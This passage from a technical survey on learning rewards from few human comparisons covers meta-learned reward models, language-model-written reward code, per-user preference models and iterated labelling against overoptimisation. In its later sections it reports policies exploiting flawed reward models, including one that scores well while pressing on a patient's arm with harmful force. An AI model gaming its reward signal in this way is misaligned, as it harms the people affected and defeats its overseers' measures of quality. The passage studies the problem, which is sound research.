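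A model with a single parameter ψ shows how MAML differs from ordinary training on all the tasks together. Suppose task A's loss is ½ψ², which is lowest at 0, and task B's is 4.5(ψ − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Ordinary training settles at 9, where the combined loss is smallest. With α at 0.1, one step on task A then moves ψ only to 8.1, and the two losses after adaptation add up to 32.9. MAML settles at 1. One step then moves ψ to 0.9 on task A or 9.1 on task B, and the losses add up to 4.05. MAML starts close to A's solution because one step on A covers only a tenth of the distance to it, while one step on B covers nine tenths.

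On a new task, the training loop resembles PEBBLE's. It usually holds a feedback session every 5,000 steps and chooses pairs by how much an ensemble of three reward models disagrees about them. Unlike PEBBLE, it resets the reward models to their pre-trained parameters after each session and adapts them again on all the comparisons collected so far.

When Hejna and Sadigh continued training the reward models from where the last session had ended, instead of resetting them, the results were generally better than PEBBLE's but worse than with the reset. MAML prepares a model to learn quickly from one particular starting point. A model already adjusted to the first few answers, which describe a clumsy early policy, probably loses some of that advantage.

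### What the 20-fold saving leaves out

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They allowed a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had used: 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. On five of the six tasks, the policy eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons. Halving that number made little difference to Hejna and Sadigh's method on three tasks.

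A simulated rater supplied all of these labels and those for pre-training, which covered ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. The six new tasks together used 4,900 comparisons instead of 98,000, or about 15,500 fewer per task. If every label took the same effort, the comparisons saved would match those used in pre-training only after about 97 new tasks.

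People only need to label comparisons for the new task, because a program can label them for any task that already has a reward function. The method therefore makes most sense for someone who has written reward functions for several tasks and wants to avoid writing the next one. Labeling the earlier tasks by hand would take 1,250 to 2,080 hours, assuming 1.5 million comparisons at 3–5 seconds each.

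### Pairs that looked identical

The smaller query budgets made trials with people practical. One user, an expert who knew the benchmarks, trained policies on four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 queries per policy. Answering all the queries for a task took between 22 minutes and an hour, with four policies training in parallel.

The user often couldn't tell the two clips apart, because the pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement showed arm movements that differed only slightly in joint position. Hejna and Sadigh added a "skip" option, chose more pairs at random and let the policy train longer between sessions. Skipped queries still counted towards the budget.

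Pre-training also made the queries easier to answer on the robot-arm tasks, because it led the arm towards objects early on. Near the end of the window trial, the user chose between a closed window and an open one. PEBBLE's queries at the same stage showed two similar arm positions, and PEBBLE never learned to close the window from human feedback.

Three more people then trained a simple two-jointed arm to reach a target, using 48 queries each. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four users. It performed fairly well when at least 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, and worse below that.

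Hejna and Sadigh tested policies on a real robot arm, but trained them in simulation with simulated comparisons instead of human feedback. They used 200 comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The few-shot policies ended closer to the target than PEBBLE's in all four tests. For the two reaching targets, their average errors were 6.1 and 5.6 cm, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. For the two pushing targets, they were 18.8 and 5.6 cm, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. However, all of these averages exceed the distances that Hejna and Sadigh counted as success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

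### Asking a language model to write the reward

Meta-learning needs a set of related earlier tasks. *In-Context Preference Learning*, which Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, tested with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, instead gets its earlier knowledge from a language model. There is no neural reward model to fit. The reward is a short Python program, and the language model revises it after seeing which behaviour a person preferred:

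1. The language model receives a one-sentence description of the task and the simulator's basic code. It writes six different reward functions.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one.
3. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives the code behind both videos and a record of how each term of the reward changed during training. It also gets a summary of how the winning code has changed between rounds. It then writes six new functions.

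After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

For a humanoid meant to run as fast as possible, a typical reward function rewards speed and an upright posture and penalizes force and awkward joint angles. In one run with a simulated rater, the first winning function had a weight of 0.5 on speed. Later versions raised this to 0.8, and the last one added a term for staying upright. The true score rose from 5.8 to 8.2.

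Yu and colleagues count the human effort as 49 comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds, and choosing among the five winners takes another four. With K functions per round and N rounds, the general formula is

Q = N[(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1

The answers carry less information than 49 independent comparisons, which could provide up to 49 bits. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so each round provides at most 4.9 bits. The final choice brings the total to at most 27 bits.

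### How much of the saving comes from feedback?

Yu and colleagues report that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than PEBBLE and two similar methods. The table shows the methods' scores on seven of nine simulated tasks, taken from the journal version of *ICPL* by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026). Every method got the maximum score on the other two. A simulated rater supplied all the answers. Higher scores are better, and the first two tasks have negative scores because they measure error.

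| Task | Best rival, 49 comparisons | Best rival, 15,000 comparisons | Language model, no feedback | In-Context Preference Learning, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter | −0.90 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| Robot dog following commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Running four-legged robot | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Running humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
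| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow robot hand turning an object | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro robot hand turning an object | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

In one sense, 30-fold is an understatement, because the rivals fell short on all seven tasks even with 15,000 comparisons, 306 times as many. But feedback can't explain most of that gap. In the no-feedback test, the language model wrote 30 reward functions without learning anything about the results, and the best of them beat every rival with 15,000 comparisons on all seven tasks. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE did slightly better with 1,500 comparisons than with 15,000, and its score with 1,500 matched the language model's, at 9.36 against 9.35.

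The language model also had information that the other methods lacked. Its instructions were to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, and the official score measured the distance the humanoid covered. The instructions already stated the goal and left little to learn from comparisons, whereas PEBBLE had to infer the goal from the answers to its comparisons.

The scoring favoured the language model too. Yu and colleagues ran five experiments for each method and reported the best score. Each experiment trained one policy for a rival method but 30 for the language model, so the reported scores are the best of five and the best of 150. If the scores were independent draws from the same bell curve, the best of five would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 150 about 2.6. The journal version acknowledges that the best score depends on how many policies are trained,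 and adds average scores, on which In-Context Preference Learning still beats its rivals.

The fair test of the feedback compares In-Context Preference Learning with the language model alone, since both train 150 policies. Describing the language model alone as "no feedback" is slightly misleading, though, because the winner was chosen by its true score. A person would have needed 29 comparisons to find the best of 30 videos.

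One of Yu and colleagues' tests happens to also use 29 comparisons, to pick five winners and then the best of those. They removed the record of training, the summary of changes and the worst example, so the language model received only the winner of each round and its evaluation. This version beat the language model alone on five of the seven tasks, scoring 11.97 against 9.35 on the four-legged robot and 13.66 against 9.48 on the Shadow hand. It did slightly worse on the humanoid and much worse on the cabinet, at 0.51 against 1.00. So for the same number of comparisons, spreading them over rounds usually helped, though the runs varied a lot.

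*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, ran a similar test on Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model revises reward code using the official score. With 16 reward functions per task, writing them all at once did about as well as revising them in rounds on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. Rounds helped on the other three, which the first attempts hadn't solved. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. These experiments used scores instead of human feedback, but they also suggest that feedback helps most where the language model's first attempts fail.

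### Seven volunteers and a jump

Yu and colleagues then replaced the simulated rater with five volunteers on five of the simulated tasks. The average gain over the language model alone was about 18%, compared with 27% for the simulated rater on the same tasks.

| Task | Gain with a simulated rater | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52% | 55% |
| Four-legged robot | 29% | 19% |
| Humanoid | 11% | 1% |
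| Shadow hand | 40% | 13% |
| Allegro hand | 5% | 1% |

The quadcopter task accounts for most of the average improvement from human feedback. Its error was already small, so a reduction from 0.041 to 0.018 counts as a 55% gain. On the other four tasks, people improved the score by about 9% on average. Several differences are also much smaller than the variation between runs. For example, the Allegro scores differed by 0.26, while their standard deviations were 6.5 and 7.9.

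Some of the accuracy was lost because people had to judge the robots from videos. In the first round of one humanoid run, a volunteer correctly ruled out two robots that mostly spun around, but then chose a policy that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9. The two robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare. Yu and colleagues left the robot dog out of the human trials because viewers couldn't tell whether it was following its commands.

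The most convincing use of human judgement was in teaching a humanoid to jump like a real person, a task with no official score. The language model's usual solution was to raise one leg and push off with the other. That gets the robot off the ground, so a score based on height would reward it. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

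Twenty other people compared this jump with the best one the language model produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the one made with feedback. The no-feedback jump was hard to beat, since a volunteer had chosen it from 180 attempts. But all 20 people judged the same two videos, so while the vote shows that one guided run produced a better jump, it doesn't show how often such runs succeed.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives another reason to keep people involved. Two of its authors rated policies trained on rewards written by language models. On two tasks in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine policies earned more than 75% of the official reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. People may not agree about what they want instead, though. Across all the tasks, the two raters' scores for naturalness correlated at 0.54, while their scores for whether the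 robot had completed the task correlated at 0.83. Some faults also don't show on video. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the official reward but pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) is designed to get more out of each round of human judgement. People compare 30–40-second videos and tick boxes to say what was good or needs work. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turn their choices into scores. The system keeps a varied population of reward functions rather than building only on the latest winner, and GPT-4 modifies one or combines two of them. A weaker function with one useful term can therefore still contribute later. In the October 2026 benchmark, *REvolve* was the strongest of six published methods overall, although official scores replaced the human raters.

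### Feedback without the wait

In-Context Preference Learning requires little attention from the person but long waits. Each round trains six policies from scratch, so volunteers waited several hours between choices, and an experiment lasted two or three days. Yu and colleagues suggest training one policy continuously while its reward changes, which would bring back the changing reward of Christiano's loop.

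The wait disappears if the policy can already perform every behaviour the user might ask for. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) trained a small four-legged robot to walk according to five numbers: speed, pitch and the weights of three gaits. When a user asks for a "happy" walk, GPT-4 proposes four settings of these numbers. The robot performs them, the user ranks them, and a fitting program finds the five numbers that best explain the ranking, without any further training of the policy.

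A ranking of four walks implies six comparisons but carries at most 4.6 bits of information, because there are only 24 possible orders. The fitting program assumes that every short segment of a preferred walk is better than every segment of a less preferred one. This turns six comparisons into thousands of training examples, though it adds no information about the user. So little information can be enough because only five numbers need adjusting, and GPT-4 has already put them in roughly the right range.

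In simulated tests with five emotions and a simulated rater ranking the walks, the average squared error in those numbers was 0.22 for the combined method, 0.46 for preference learning from random candidates and 0.82 for GPT-4 alone. With only four ranked walks, preference learning from random candidates was often worse than GPT-4 alone. Five people then tried the system on a real robot, each with two behaviours they chose themselves, and preferred its walks to those of rival methods 77% of the time. When users described in words what was wrong, the walk often did not improve, perhaps because most people can recognise a gait they like more easily than they can describe it.

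*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) updates the meta-learning approach with a more general way to avoid retraining. It trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on comparisons from many tasks. On a new task, the transformer takes comparisons as part of its input and chooses actions accordingly, without changing its parameters. In one version, the input is a single labelled pair of complete runs. The method performed nearly as well as similar ones that had access to full rewards, on problems including navigation and robot control. The labels were synthetic, and as with Hejna and Sadigh's method, most of the labelling is done on the earlier tasks.

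*LAPP* (Jian et al.) also removes the person, using a language model to supply the preferences. Four-legged robots trained this way learned backflips, which neither hand-written rewards nor standard rewards from language models had produced.

### When the prior is wrong

Earlier knowledge reduces the number of comparisons needed by making some rewards much more plausible than others. If it makes the wrong ones more plausible, the person has to give extra answers to correct it. Suppose the system starts with odds of a million to one for a wrong reward over the right one, and that when the two disagree about a pair, there is a 90% chance under each reward that the person will choose the option it ranks higher. Each answer that supports the right reward then changes the odds by a factor of nine, so it takes seven such answers to make the right reward more likely. If the two rewards disagree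 on only one pair in ten, that means about 70 comparisons, more than the 64 in the window trial. A system that began with both rewards equally likely would favour the right one after the first answer that supported it.

Hejna and Sadigh saw a mild case of this when a person taught the arm to close a door. The quickest solution is to slam the arm into the door, but their pre-trained reward model favored grasping the handle first, as in many of the earlier tasks. PEBBLE, whose reward model wasn't pre-trained, didn't have this bias and made real progress on the door, after failing completely with the window. Hejna and Sadigh expect that on a task very unlike the earlier ones, training a reward model from scratch would beat adapting a pre-trained one, but they didn't test this. Dong and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so their results don't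 test it either.

A wrong prior also limits the options the person sees. If all six of a language model's reward functions are based on the same misunderstanding of the task, the person can only pick the least bad one, and the next six will be variations on it. Yu and colleagues found that success depended on how varied the first set was, and they relied on the language model to provide that variety. The reward code can use only the quantities the simulator provides. If a user cares about noise and the simulator doesn't model sound, the reward can't account for noise, however many comparisons the user makes.

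A developer can run a simple check on a pre-trained reward model by holding back some of the answers. If the model predicts 15 of 20 held-back comparisons correctly, it has probably learned something about the task, since guessing would do that well only 2% of the time. If it does no better than guessing, or a model trained from scratch does better, the developer should drop the pre-trained model. The check uses a large share of the few comparisons available, and it covers only behaviour that the policy has already shown.

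## How can a model be fitted to one person from a handful of choices?

Few-shot methods can treat a new user much like a new robot task. They learn most of what they need from earlier people's choices and use the new user's own choices to infer the rest. A reward model fitted to pooled raters does not account for who made each choice. If 60% of raters prefer brief answers and 40% prefer thorough ones, it predicts a 60% chance of "brief" for everyone. More data makes this estimate more precise, but the 40% who prefer thorough answers still get brief ones.

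*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) measured how much tastes can differ by having twenty people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens designed by language models. Any two participants picked the same screen 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. By the study's figures, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual's choice only about 70% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because thirteen of the participants later reviewed the 106 most evenly split pairs and kept 93% of their choices, although they could see their earlier choices.

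Training a separate reward model for each person takes far more comparisons than the five to twenty that one user might give. One alternative gives each user their own small add-on to a language model. *EXACT* (2026) reports that this method predicted users' choices with 50–59% accuracy on PRISM, a public collection of human preferences, depending on the language model. More promising methods learn nearly everything from other people and estimate only a few numbers for each individual.

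### A few weights per person

In *Meta Reward Modeling*, the method that Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced, a user's reward is a weighted mix of K shared components:

r_u(x, y) = w_u,1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_u,K · φ_K(x, y)

The model learns the components φ from everyone's comparisons and fits only the weights w_u to the individual user. Using more than two components brought no noticeable gain.

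The system learns both the starting weights and the components with MAML, the meta-learning method that Hejna and Sadigh used for robot arms. It treats each training user as a separate task. Users who remain hard to predict after the practice step count for more, because the system multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the batch. With γ at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.73 for a loss half a point above the median and 0.27 for a loss half a point below it.

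Suppose the two components measure how brief and how thorough an answer is. A new user starts with weights of 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for thoroughness because most earlier users liked short answers. Each query pairs an answer that scores 1 for brevity and 0 for thoroughness with one that scores the reverse. The thorough answer's weighted score starts 0.4 below the brief one's, so the model gives it a 40% chance of being chosen.

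The new user picks the thorough answer three times. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each choice raises the "thorough" weight and lowers the "brief" weight by the step size times the probability the model had given the other answer. With a step size of 0.2 and a probability of 0.6, the total shift is 3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The weights become 0.34 for "brief" and 0.66 for "thorough", and the predicted chance of choosing the thorough answer rises to 58%. If the user had picked the brief answer in one of the three choices, that chance would be 48%, and the model would have almost no basis for favoring either answer.

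*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses named features instead of unlabeled learned components, so that a user can see which ones affect the answers and switch some off. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and proposes 20 features, such as how humorous an answer is, without access to anyone's choices. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The feature's value is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 40% on a score of 3 and 60% on a score of 4 gives 3.6.

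The user picks one answer to each question, and a fitting program finds the 20 weights λ that make those picks most likely:

P(user picks answer k) = exp(R_k) / Σⱼ exp(R_j), where R_k = Σ_f λ_f φ_f(answer k)

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitting problem has no misleading local optima. Fitting the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a conventional reward model for each of them took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip.

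Fitted weights can also be used to train a policy that writes new options, which may suit the user better on average than the ones they chose. One simulated user was Grog, a barbarian in a fantasy game who prefers blunt force, and few of the available actions suited him. A language-model judge rated how well actions suited Grog, and those labelled as his choices averaged 2.87 out of 5. New actions written by a policy trained on his fitted reward averaged 3.30.

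### Adapting without fitting any weights

A language model can also use the examples directly. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that changes the model's internal activity while leaving its parameters alone. The model processes each labelled example together with the correct verdict, and the system records the output of each attention head, one of the many small units that move information between words. It averages these outputs over the n examples:

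μ_h = (1/n) Σᵢ z_h,i

A search then selects the heads whose averages help most on validation examples. To score a new answer, the system prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about whether the answer meets the criterion, inserts the stored averages at the selected heads, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a seven-billion-parameter model using averaged activations reached 76.1% accuracy with 12 examples per category and 77.2% with up to 130. The same model scored 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt instead, and 72.0% with no examples. The method worked particularly well for narrow criteria such as safety. But each set of examples defined a shared criterion, so these tests did not measure whether averaged activations can capture one person's taste. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules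 out most commercial models.

In-Context Reward Adaptation, from Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trains a transformer to take a person's past comparisons as input and predict their next choice. For past comparison l, write d_l for the difference in features between the two options, and z_l for the choice, +1 or −1. The simplest version computes

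P(new choice is +1) = σ( (1/N) Σ_l z_l · d_lᵀ U d_new )

The matrix U is trained on data from earlier people and then stays fixed. Each past choice affects the prediction according to how closely its features match those of the new pair.

### Why bare choices can mislead

Sun and colleagues proved that this version can stay wrong about some people even after unlimited comparisons, because choices saturate. Suppose a user values thoroughness at 4 per unit and politeness at 1 per unit, and each past pair differed by one unit in just one quality. The average of z is tanh(gap/2), which is 0.96 for thoroughness and 0.46 for politeness, so a preference four times as strong looks only about twice as strong.

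An answer that is one unit more thorough than its rival but three units less polite has a true advantage of 4 − 3 = 1, so this user would choose it 73% of the time. If U treats both qualities alike, the transformer computes a value proportional to 0.96 − 3 × 0.46 = −0.42 and predicts that the user would choose the rival.

Sun and colleagues' proof that adaptation from binary choices is "fundamentally impossible" covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. Ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices would recover the right weights, because it doesn't depend on average choices growing in proportion to preference strength. But preference strength is hard to estimate from a handful of choices with any method. Someone who picks the thorough answer five times out of five might have a reward gap of 2 or 10.

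Response times can supply the missing information, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In that model,

gap = ½ × (average of z) / (average response time)

In the model's units, decisions take 0.23 on average at a gap of 1 and 0.12 at a gap of 4. Dividing 0.46 by 0.23 gives 2, and dividing 0.96 by 0.12 gives 8. Half of each result is the original gap, 1 or 4. The ratio is proportional to preference strength, so a fixed matrix can decode it.

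In simulations, response times raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5%. They slightly reduced it on familiar kinds, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used stored choices between food options by 42 real people and tested on participants left out of training:

| Past choices in the input | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
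| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain on real choices is smaller, but it grows with the number of examples. The theory averages response times over many people with identical preferences, whereas a model fitted to one person has only that person's response times, which may include interruptions. For long texts, response time would also depend on reading speed.

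Asking people how much better the preferred option is removes the need to time their answers, but people may use the same words for different strengths of preference. When Peng and colleagues offered "better" and "much better", participants chose "better" for anywhere from 6% to 99.5% of their answers. The system would therefore have to learn how each user uses the scale as well as what they like.

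### How much does the personal part add?

The PRISM dataset has become a common test of personal adaptation. Its 1,500 participants talked with language models and rated the answers. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset in which the same person rates several models' answers to one prompt on a numerical scale (1 to 100). Cai and colleagues removed people with too few dialogues, which left 1,287 users with about six dialogues each. They trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half, always testing on separate dialogues.

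Their other dataset, Reddit TLDR, has only 40 raters, who each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries. For the results below, the system trained on 100 comparisons from each familiar rater and adapted to each new rater with 50. The table gives the average accuracy over both groups.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model, older version | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| One model fitted to pooled comparisons | 64.4% | 67.8% |
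| Prompt with a persona inferred from past choices | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Low-rank reward modelling, an earlier weighted mix | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older text representations | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer text representations | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The best version beats the pooled model by 0.9 points on PRISM, or about one extra correct prediction in 110. Some of that lead probably comes from its newer text representations, since the pooled model apparently used the older ones. With the older representations, the lead is 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on Reddit TLDR. The pooled baseline isn't unusually weak, since *PEBS* (2026) independently reports 64.0% accuracy for a pooled seven-billion-parameter model on new PRISM users.

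There is little sign that averages hide large gains for unusual users. With the older representations, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 37.9% of choices correctly for the tenth of familiar PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, compared with 35.9% without meta-learning. Both figures understate true accuracy for these users, because any group selected for low scores includes some people whose scores were low by chance. If every user had 15 test pairs and the same true accuracy of 65%, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%.

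Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, question whether the personal part adds anything on such data. They split each user's weights into shared and personal parts, then set the personal part to zero. On Community Alignment, another multi-country dataset, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and they found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM either. Adapting to a new person from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, because the personal weights fitted noise.

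The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong enough. When the researchers assigned opposite preferences to two groups of PRISM users, personal weights reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single set of weights shared by all users. The method could still have missed weaker or more complicated tastes.

Later work found that some strong results for low-rank reward modelling were due to a formatting error. The released code stored each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, but each chosen answer as plain text. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

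Cai and colleagues' small gain is compatible with these findings. Meta-learning improves the shared components and the starting weights, which help every user before any personal update. Their ablation study removed the meta-learning, the extra emphasis on difficult users and the mix of components, but not the personal update. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, so the update probably contributes something.

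PRISM may also be poorly suited to studying personal taste. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that its participants didn't judge the same prompts and answers, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in what people were shown. To get overlapping judgements, the researchers had language models imitate the participants. Personalisation then worked much better, though simulated users probably follow a description more consistently than real people do.

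The same caution applies to *FaST*, whose users were all simulated by GPT-4o. With about 50 to 64 training choices per user, its fitted weights predicted 69.4% of choices among three actions in the fantasy game and 75.3% among four explanations. Putting all of those training choices in a prompt instead gave 45.5% and 30.0%, not far above chance. On the explanations, *FaST* kept its accuracy with as few as 16 choices. But the simulated users differed only in the expertise, detail and tone they wanted, which suits a method built on a few named features.

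Those figures also understate what prompting can do. Thonet and colleagues suspect that the prompted model struggled with the format, which required it to answer with an option's number. When the task was to write an answer and a language model judged the results, prompting with the examples and a short reasoning step had an average win rate of 75% over the unadapted model, compared with 78% for the best version of *FaST*.

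### Choosing the first questions

If a new user will answer only eight questions, the system should choose them well. Peng and colleagues represent a new user as a mixture of earlier participants. Each earlier participant d starts with an equal weight π(d), and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every choice c on a pair x:

new π(d) ∝ π(d) × P(c | x, d)

Suppose there are 20 earlier participants, each with a weight of 5%, and a new user chooses a dark screen over a light one. If ten of the earlier participants had an 80% chance of making that choice and the other ten had a 20% chance, their weights become 8% and 2% each. The system always asks the question expected to give the most information about which earlier participants the user resembles. Later questions depend on earlier answers, and in a live test each of the 12 users received a different sequence of questions.

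To predict a choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 most visually similar pairs in its collection and averages earlier participants' choices on those pairs, weighted by visual similarity and by π. In a test on stored choices, its accuracy was 61.1% before any questions and 62.1% after eight. GPT-5.2 reached 56.8% with the same eight examples in its prompt, and 58.0% when it first summarised them as a guide to the user's taste. Most of the system's advantage over prompting therefore came from the earlier participants' choices and was present before the new user answered any questions.

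Shenfeld and colleagues use a weighted mix of components and choose the pair whose predicted preference could change most, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. Peng and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for their whole set of questions. Simulated users with clear-cut tastes may again partly explain the difference.

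### Letting the user judge the result

In most of these experiments, the system learns from some of a person's stored comparisons and predicts the rest, so the person never sees an answer adapted to them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they generated no text, ran no human evaluation and assumed that tastes stay fixed. Other people are an imperfect substitute for the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between trained annotators on personalised answers, and a correlation of about 0.3 between their ratings and the scores of reward models trained to predict those ratings.

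Two studies did go back to the users to test the results. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, then had each compare 15 adapted answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In Peng and colleagues' live test, 12 new users wrote a description of their taste and answered eight questions, which takes two or three minutes. A language model then designed 16 screens per request from the description. Screens that the learned preference model picked from these had a win rate of 60% across all comparisons, compared with 51% for screens that a language model picked using the description.

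These are the most encouraging results for real users, but neither comparison isolates the effect of fitting the model to one person. The adapted answers might have been better for almost anyone. Peng and colleagues didn't include screens their model picked before the eight questions, when it relied entirely on the shared taste of earlier participants. Those screens might have done nearly as well, since the questions added only one point of accuracy on stored choices.

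A better test would show each user three unlabelled answers: one adapted to them, one adapted to another user and one based on the average weights. If the personal weights matter, users should prefer the answer adapted to them over the other two. Their judgements could then update the weights for another round, which neither study tried. A second round would also show whether the first weights were wrong for someone. For example, a user who chose three thorough answers may find, after a week of long replies, that they only wanted more detail on those three questions.

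## Does fresh labelling stop a model from exploiting its reward model?

Every reward model overrates some answers, whether it stands for one user or for thousands of raters. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including the overrated ones. With enough training, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Anthropic turned to labelling in rounds because its reward model had become unreliable at high scores. Later experiments confirm that fresh labels delay overoptimisation and make it milder, but don't eliminate it.

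### How training finds the overrated answers

Random error alone would make training less efficient without making the answers worse. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that an answer scoring 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. One scoring 6 points above would be 3 points better, so higher scores would still indicate better answers. But in the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell. A likely reason is that reward models make larger errors on kinds of answer that raters have rarely judged.

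Suppose, for example, that true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 99% of answers that resemble labelled ones, and 2 on the unfamiliar 1%. A new round of labels then reduces the 2 to 0.5, except on one answer in 10,000.

| Score | Share of unfamiliar answers, before new labels | Average true quality, before | Average true quality, after |
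|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 | Over 99% | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The unfamiliar answers dominate the highest scores, though they are no better than the others, because large errors produce such scores much more often than real quality does. The new labels move the best stopping point from a score of about 3.5 to about 5 and raise quality there from about 2.5 to 3.8. If training continues past that point, the model reaches the rare answers that are still unlabelled, and quality falls again.

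Gao and colleagues measured the shape of this rise and fall. A reward model with six billion parameters served as the simulated rater, and they fitted smaller reward models to its labels. They then either trained a policy with reinforcement learning or used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

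best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

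### Four rounds with a simulated rater

All of those labels were collected before training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the effect of adding new labels in rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million. A seven-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human rater. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater labelled which answer was better. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

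In the first round, the true reward collapsed to negative values once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the starting model kept a positive true reward even at that divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward also narrowed from round to round.

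Wolf and colleagues varied three choices that a developer has to make in every round:

| Choice | Options | Result with the small reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All so far; a sample from every round; only the newest | Keeping all was clearly best, and sampling slightly beat using only the newest |
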